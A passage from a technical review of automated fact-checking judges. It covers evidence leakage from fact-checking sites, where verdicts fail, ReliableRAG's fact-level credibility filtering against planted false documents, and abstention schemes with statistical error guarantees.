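*RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for excluding fact-checking sites, which is to prevent answer leakage. Its benchmark takes social media posts with images, and their correct verdicts, from articles by the fact-checking site Snopes. A model that searched the open web could find the Snopes article and copy its verdict. The researchers therefore removed results from major fact-checking sites and any page published on or after the date of the Snopes article.

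The exclusion makes the test fairer but removes some of the best evidence. False claims tend to recur, so an old fact-check is often the quickest way to check a new post. Schlichtkrull notes that researchers see using past fact-checks as "cheating", because none may exist when a claim first appears. He still recommends that deployed systems search databases of them.

RW-Post gives some idea of how much good evidence is worth. From the text of a post alone, GPT-4o-mini classified 30.6% of posts correctly. With the evidence that Snopes had used, it reached 84.5%. A search system built on the same model, working under the exclusion rules, managed 57.8%. Not all of the 27-point gap comes from worse evidence, because the two set-ups differ in other ways, and descriptions of evidence taken from a fact-checker's article may hint at the verdict. (The search system also labels each source as reliable,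 unreliable, satire or unsure, but the researchers ran their test of its separate parts on a version without that step.)

Leakage may have affected the results on publisher information too. Ge and colleagues took their claims and correct answers from fact-checkers, and the Full Fact example shows that they left at least some fact-checking sites in the search results. Background text could help partly by pointing the model to the fact-checkers. That would be useful in practice, but not for a claim that no fact-checker had covered.

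Developers could run a judge both ways and report both scores. Suppose it is right about 90% of claims that a fact-checker has already covered and 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 87% if fact-checkers had covered nine in ten of the claims, and 63% if they had covered only one in ten. The second case is probably closer to how most judges are used, because fact-checkers write about viral rumours and politicians' statements, while many of the claims a judge checks are about things like who voices a cartoon surfer or which document defines an internet protocol.

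## Filtering evidence and declining to judge: ReliableRAG and risk-controlled verdicts

Developers can use publisher ratings to help choose which sites a judge reads. They can also filter individual statements on a page, or let the judge decline to give a verdict when its evidence is weak. Filtering can only correct verdicts that went wrong because of bad evidence, so its value depends on how common those verdicts are.

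### Errors with the right evidence at hand

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the verdict. Of these, 193 came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two sets of claims based on Wikipedia, and 100 came from AVeriTeC. The judge, a small open-weight model called Qwen 3.5 9B, could also answer "not enough information".

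In the easy condition, the system searched small collections that held only evidence selected by human annotators. One search returned the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and in 56 of those cases the judge had the complete evidence. In two others, evidence was lost before it reached the judge, and the remaining four were technical failures.

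In 33 of the 56 cases, the final answer was "not enough information" when it should have been "supported" or "refuted". The judge itself declined to give a verdict in 15 of them. For example, it read that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a science fiction film but would not infer that it isn't a horror film. That caution is defensible, since a film can be both.

In the other 18 cases, the judge reached a verdict and an automatic check overruled it. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge's reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but its verdict was "supported". The check detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another check required evidence of who said what when a claim contained a reporting verb. It withheld a correct verdict on the claim "35% of revenue goes to states"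 because it misclassified "states" as a verb. On AVeriTeC, the checks reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

### When the evidence is hard to find

Pavlíček and colleagues then checked the same claims against 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 55 million passages from archived web pages. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The table covers errors on claims that had reference evidence.

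| What happened to the evidence | Easy condition | Hard condition |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but dropped before the judge saw it | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence reached the judge | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

The two columns are not fully comparable. For AVeriTeC in the hard condition, "complete" means that the judge saw a passage from every page the annotators had cited, but those passages might not include the one that settles the claim. Missing evidence doesn't prove that the search caused the error. For 60 AVeriTeC claims, at least one cited page was missing from the collection, and the system still got 23 of those claims right.

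The two conditions need different fixes. When the judge already has the evidence, another search adds cost without correcting the error. Developers instead need a better model, clearer instructions about which inferences it may draw, or better checks on its verdicts. When the evidence is missing, a better model can't recover it, so developers need a larger collection or a search that ranks the right passages higher.

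Searching more often brought no clear improvement. An agent that chose its own searches made about nine model calls per claim, compared with one for the single-search method. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search scored 55.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The larger collection also made the system decline less often when it should have. Of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", it correctly declined to judge 49 in the easy condition and 14 in the hard one. The small collections held nothing about the subject of 39 of these claims. The full Wikipedia supplied related pages, and the judge usually gave a definite verdict after reading them. The researchers did not check these verdicts individually, so some may have been right. But a judge that declines only when it finds nothing relevant will rarely decline on the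 open web.

Neither condition included live search or text written to mislead, so the study can't measure how many errors a filter for false pages would prevent. A filter would probably find more to remove on the web, because conflicting pages caused most of the failures Hu and colleagues found in two strong systems.

### How ReliableRAG scores facts

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that rates individual facts instead of whole publishers. The filter was built for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using retrieved documents, and the paper does not test it on judging.

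A language model first breaks each document into short facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". A second model, the evaluator, rates the credibility of each fact from 0 to 10, using only its own knowledge. In the prompt's worked example, the statement that Albert Einstein was the first recipient of the Nobel Prize in Physics, in 1921, gets 0. The first recipient was Wilhelm Röntgen, in 1901.

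The system then ranks the facts for each question:

reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

The researchers chose these weights by testing different values on a separate set of questions.

One question asks which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use after Leo Harris made a handshake deal with Walt Disney. A planted document says it was Mickey Mouse. A model selects one of the top-ranked facts, that the deal covered Donald Duck, then adds another, that Donald Duck was created in 1934. At each step, the model can add another fact or stop. The system builds several such chains in parallel and passes the five most probable to the model that writes the answer.

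### How much the scores helped

Each question came with 10 or 20 Wikipedia documents. Jiang and colleagues added a false document that supported a wrong answer. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B's answer exactly matched the reference answer. Every column after the first shows results with the false document included.

| Question set | Ordinary RAG, no false document | Ordinary RAG | Low-scored documents removed | ReliableRAG, evaluator's scores | ReliableRAG, perfect scores |
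|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.9% | 19.3% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 53.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.5% | 12.5% | 23.4% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| MuSiQue | 18.9% | 3.3% | 15.3% | 19.5% | 29.1% |

A single false document did severe damage, but simply removing low-scoring documents undid much of it. ReliableRAG added another 1.7 to 6.5 percentage points with this model, and up to 9.4 with the other two tested.

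For the last column, the researchers gave every Wikipedia document the top score and every planted one a low score, which no real system could do. Using the evaluator's scores instead lowered performance by 9.6 to 15.5 points.

The credibility scores may contribute less than the table suggests. In a separate test, the researchers removed the scoring step but kept the rest of the system, which then scored 37.8%, 30.1% and 17.2% on the three sets. Adding the evaluator's credibility scores improved these results by only 2.5 points on HotpotQA and 2.3 on MuSiQue, and did not improve the result on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of the gain over ordinary RAG seems to come from splitting documents into facts and linking them.

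The evaluator's weakness also shows in its area under the curve (AUC), which was 0.86 for documents and 0.67 for single facts, where guessing would give 0.5. An AUC of 0.86 means the evaluator would score a randomly chosen Wikipedia document above a randomly chosen planted one about 86% of the time, counting ties as half.

The second figure probably understates the evaluator's ability, because the test counted every fact from a planted document as bad, and some of those facts were true. If half of them were true and the evaluator scored these like facts from Wikipedia, an AUC of 0.84 on the false ones would produce the same result:

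0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.67

The evaluator was GLM-4-Flash, a small model that also wrote the false documents. In a simplified version of the system, a larger evaluator raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%, so better models should make better filters.

Another problem is that the most useful fact on a page is often the claim being judged, or its direct contradiction. A judge that used this filter would rate that fact from memory, which amounts to judging the claim without search.

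For the PayPal claim, suppose that relevance and credibility both run from 0 to 1, and that the evaluator's training ended in 2025. It might give a credibility of 0.9 to "PayPal, chief executive, Alex Chriss" and 0.2 to "PayPal, chief executive, Enrique Lores". If both facts have a relevance of 0.9, the outdated one scores 0.90 and the current one 0.48, so the filter would remove the page that the judge needed.

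### Memory, search or no verdict

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by Badshah and colleagues, describes a judge that rules from memory, searches for evidence or declines to rule, depending on how certain it is.

The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. The system reads the probability p that the judge assigned to "True", as opposed to "False", and calculates its uncertainty:

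uncertainty = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the result is 0.10 when p is 0.98 and 0.67 when p is 0.6. If the uncertainty is below a first limit, the system keeps the verdict and doesn't search. Otherwise, it searches for the question, adds the results to the prompt and has the judge decide again. If the new uncertainty is below a second limit, the system keeps the second verdict. If not, the judge abstains and flags the answer for a person to review.

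The developers set the two limits using calibration questions whose correct verdicts they already know. For each pair of limits, they count how many verdicts the judge would give and how many would be wrong. They then calculate an upper bound on the error rate with the standard Clopper–Pearson method, to allow for luck in the sample. For example, 40 errors in 500 verdicts is a rate of 8%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 10.3%, so that pair fails a target of 10%. With 35 errors, the bound is about 9.2% and the pair passes. Of the pairs that pass, the developers choose the one that gives the most verdicts.

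### What the guarantee covers

The researchers prove with 95% confidence that, for any pair of limits fixed in advance, the true error rate among the judge's verdicts is no higher than the upper bound. The proof assumes that the calibration questions and later questions are independent samples from the same population. The judge, the answering model and the kind of task must also stay the same. The guarantee applies to the search results that the developers used for calibration.

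The table gives results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers. "Coverage" is the share of answers on which the judge gave a verdict. The corrected figures come from a stricter version explained below.

| Question set | Errors, 10% target | Coverage | Corrected coverage | Errors, 20% target | Coverage | Corrected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8% | 63% | 1% | 16% | 100% | 93% |
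| Natural Questions | 5% | 2% | 0% | 18% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 9% | 87% | 0% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 4% | 0% | 18% | 74% | 30% |

Average errors stayed within the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set, but keeping them there meant leaving many answers unjudged. With a target of 5%, this judge ruled on 12% of the TriviaQA answers and almost none in the other sets. Answers from the stronger Llama 3.1 70B were harder to judge. On HotpotQA, no judge ruled on more than 53% of them, even with a target of 20%.

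The proof does not cover the main results, because the researchers did not fix the limits in advance. They compared up to a million pairs of limits on the same questions they used to calculate the bound, so a pair could pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a correction that restores the guarantee, but it reduces coverage to 1% or less on every set at the 10% target. They consider the correction much too strict, since neighbouring limits accept nearly the same verdicts. A developer could avoid the correction by choosing the limits on one set of questions and testing only that pair on a fresh set.

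It is also unclear how much of the coverage came from the search results. At the 20% target on HotpotQA, the judge ruled on 5% of answers from memory and 74% with search. With the search prompt but no evidence, it ruled on 57%. So about three-quarters of the gain came without any evidence, perhaps because the new prompt changed how the judge expressed its confidence. Search did improve the verdicts themselves, raising accuracy on HotpotQA from 58% to 76% before any abstention.

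The guarantee limits total errors but sets no separate limit on false acceptances. A judge that passes everything can look accurate when most answers are right, as with BAFE's biographies, so a low error target does not by itself make a judge useful for testing accurate models.

Abstention can also distort a benchmark score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge declines to rule on 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Even if the judge's other verdicts are all correct, the model scores 65 out of 70, or 93%, instead of 80%. Developers should report coverage beside the score and have people grade at least a sample of the answers that the judge declined.

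Similar guarantees can be weaker. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) limits the share of all runs that a system accepts and gets wrong, counting each abstention as zero risk. A system that accepted 10% of cases and got half of those wrong would meet a 5% limit. Under Badshah and colleagues' definition, which covers only accepted cases, its error rate would be 50%.

### Errors that remain after search

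Badshah and colleagues sort the errors that search failed to fix into four classes:

- The question was ambiguous, and the search returned pages on something else.
- The snippets were relevant but lacked the deciding fact.
- The evidence was there, but the judge misread it.
- The answer was close in meaning to the reference, but the automatic grader that supplied the "correct" verdicts treated them as different.

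They do not report how common each class was. None of the classes covers a false or outdated page that clearly supports the wrong verdict, the same gap as in the error analysis of SAGE. The prompt also makes such errors likely, because it instructs the judge to choose "True" if the search results support the answer and has no instructions about the quality or date of the sources.

Giving one judge nine search results instead of three did not help. Coverage at the 20% target stayed about the same on three question sets and fell from 48% to 36% on PopQA.

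### When the web changes

To test the judge against a changing web, the researchers repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later. The pages had changed considerably, with an average overlap of 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, on a scale where two lists of three pages that share two score 0.5. With the old limits, errors still stayed within every target, and coverage hardly fell.

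This is good evidence that ordinary turnover in search results doesn't necessarily break the calibration. But most answers to these trivia questions don't change in three months, so new pages could be just as useful as the old ones. The test doesn't show what happens when the facts change or when false pages spread.

A small calculation shows how the guarantee could fail. Imagine a judge that gets 8% of its verdicts wrong on stable facts and 80% wrong on facts that have recently changed. If changed facts make up 2% of its verdicts during calibration, its error rate is:

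0.98 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.094

This meets a 10% target. If the share later rises to 10%, the rate becomes:

0.90 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.152

The judge has not changed, but its error rate is now 1.5 times the target. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which develops guarantees for changing data, cites evidence that a guarantee can fail after such a shift unless developers verify it again.

Abstention would catch these errors only if the judge's uncertainty score rose, which may not happen. The score measures confidence in a verdict, and that confidence can be high when the verdict is wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models that answer questions, and adds that developers need to recalibrate the limits for each subject area.

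A model's confidence may also be less informative when the evidence is poor. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that the confidence of models answering questions matched their accuracy very well when some retrieved documents supported the right answer, but less well when none did.

If three search results repeat the same false statement, a judge may become more confident, especially if it mistakes copies for independent reports. Asking it several times wouldn't help, because it would read the same pages each time. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) calls this "retrieval-state lock-in". In one example, a question-answering system kept retrieving the same coherent but wrong set of facts, so its repeated answers agreed. A separate check showed that the retrieved passages contradicted the answer, but this check would miss a false page that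 supported the answer.

The first step has a similar weakness, because the judge searches only when its confidence is low. A judge trained in 2025 might have high confidence that Alex Chriss runs PayPal and accept that outdated claim in August 2026 without searching. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring a search for facts that often change, such as who holds a job, even when the judge's confidence is high.

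A verdict can also be correct even when the search behind it was bad. Opoku and Banahene prove that a system that checks only its final answers can miss failures in earlier steps. If 1,000 verdicts include 50 that are wrong and 80 that are right despite evidence that doesn't support them, the error rate is 5%, but the process failed in 130 cases. The 80 lucky verdicts give little reason to trust the system on the next set of questions. Grading the evidence separately during calibration would reveal these 80 cases.

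Developers can recalibrate with recent questions, including facts that have just changed, but they need enough of them. Even with no errors at all, it takes 59 verdicts to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Opoku and Banahene suggest giving more weight to past cases that resemble current ones, and calculating how many cases the weighted sample is really worth:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

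If 20 of 1,000 past cases carry nearly all the weight in equal shares, the effective number of cases is about 20. Even if all 20 verdicts were correct, the true error rate could still be almost 14%.
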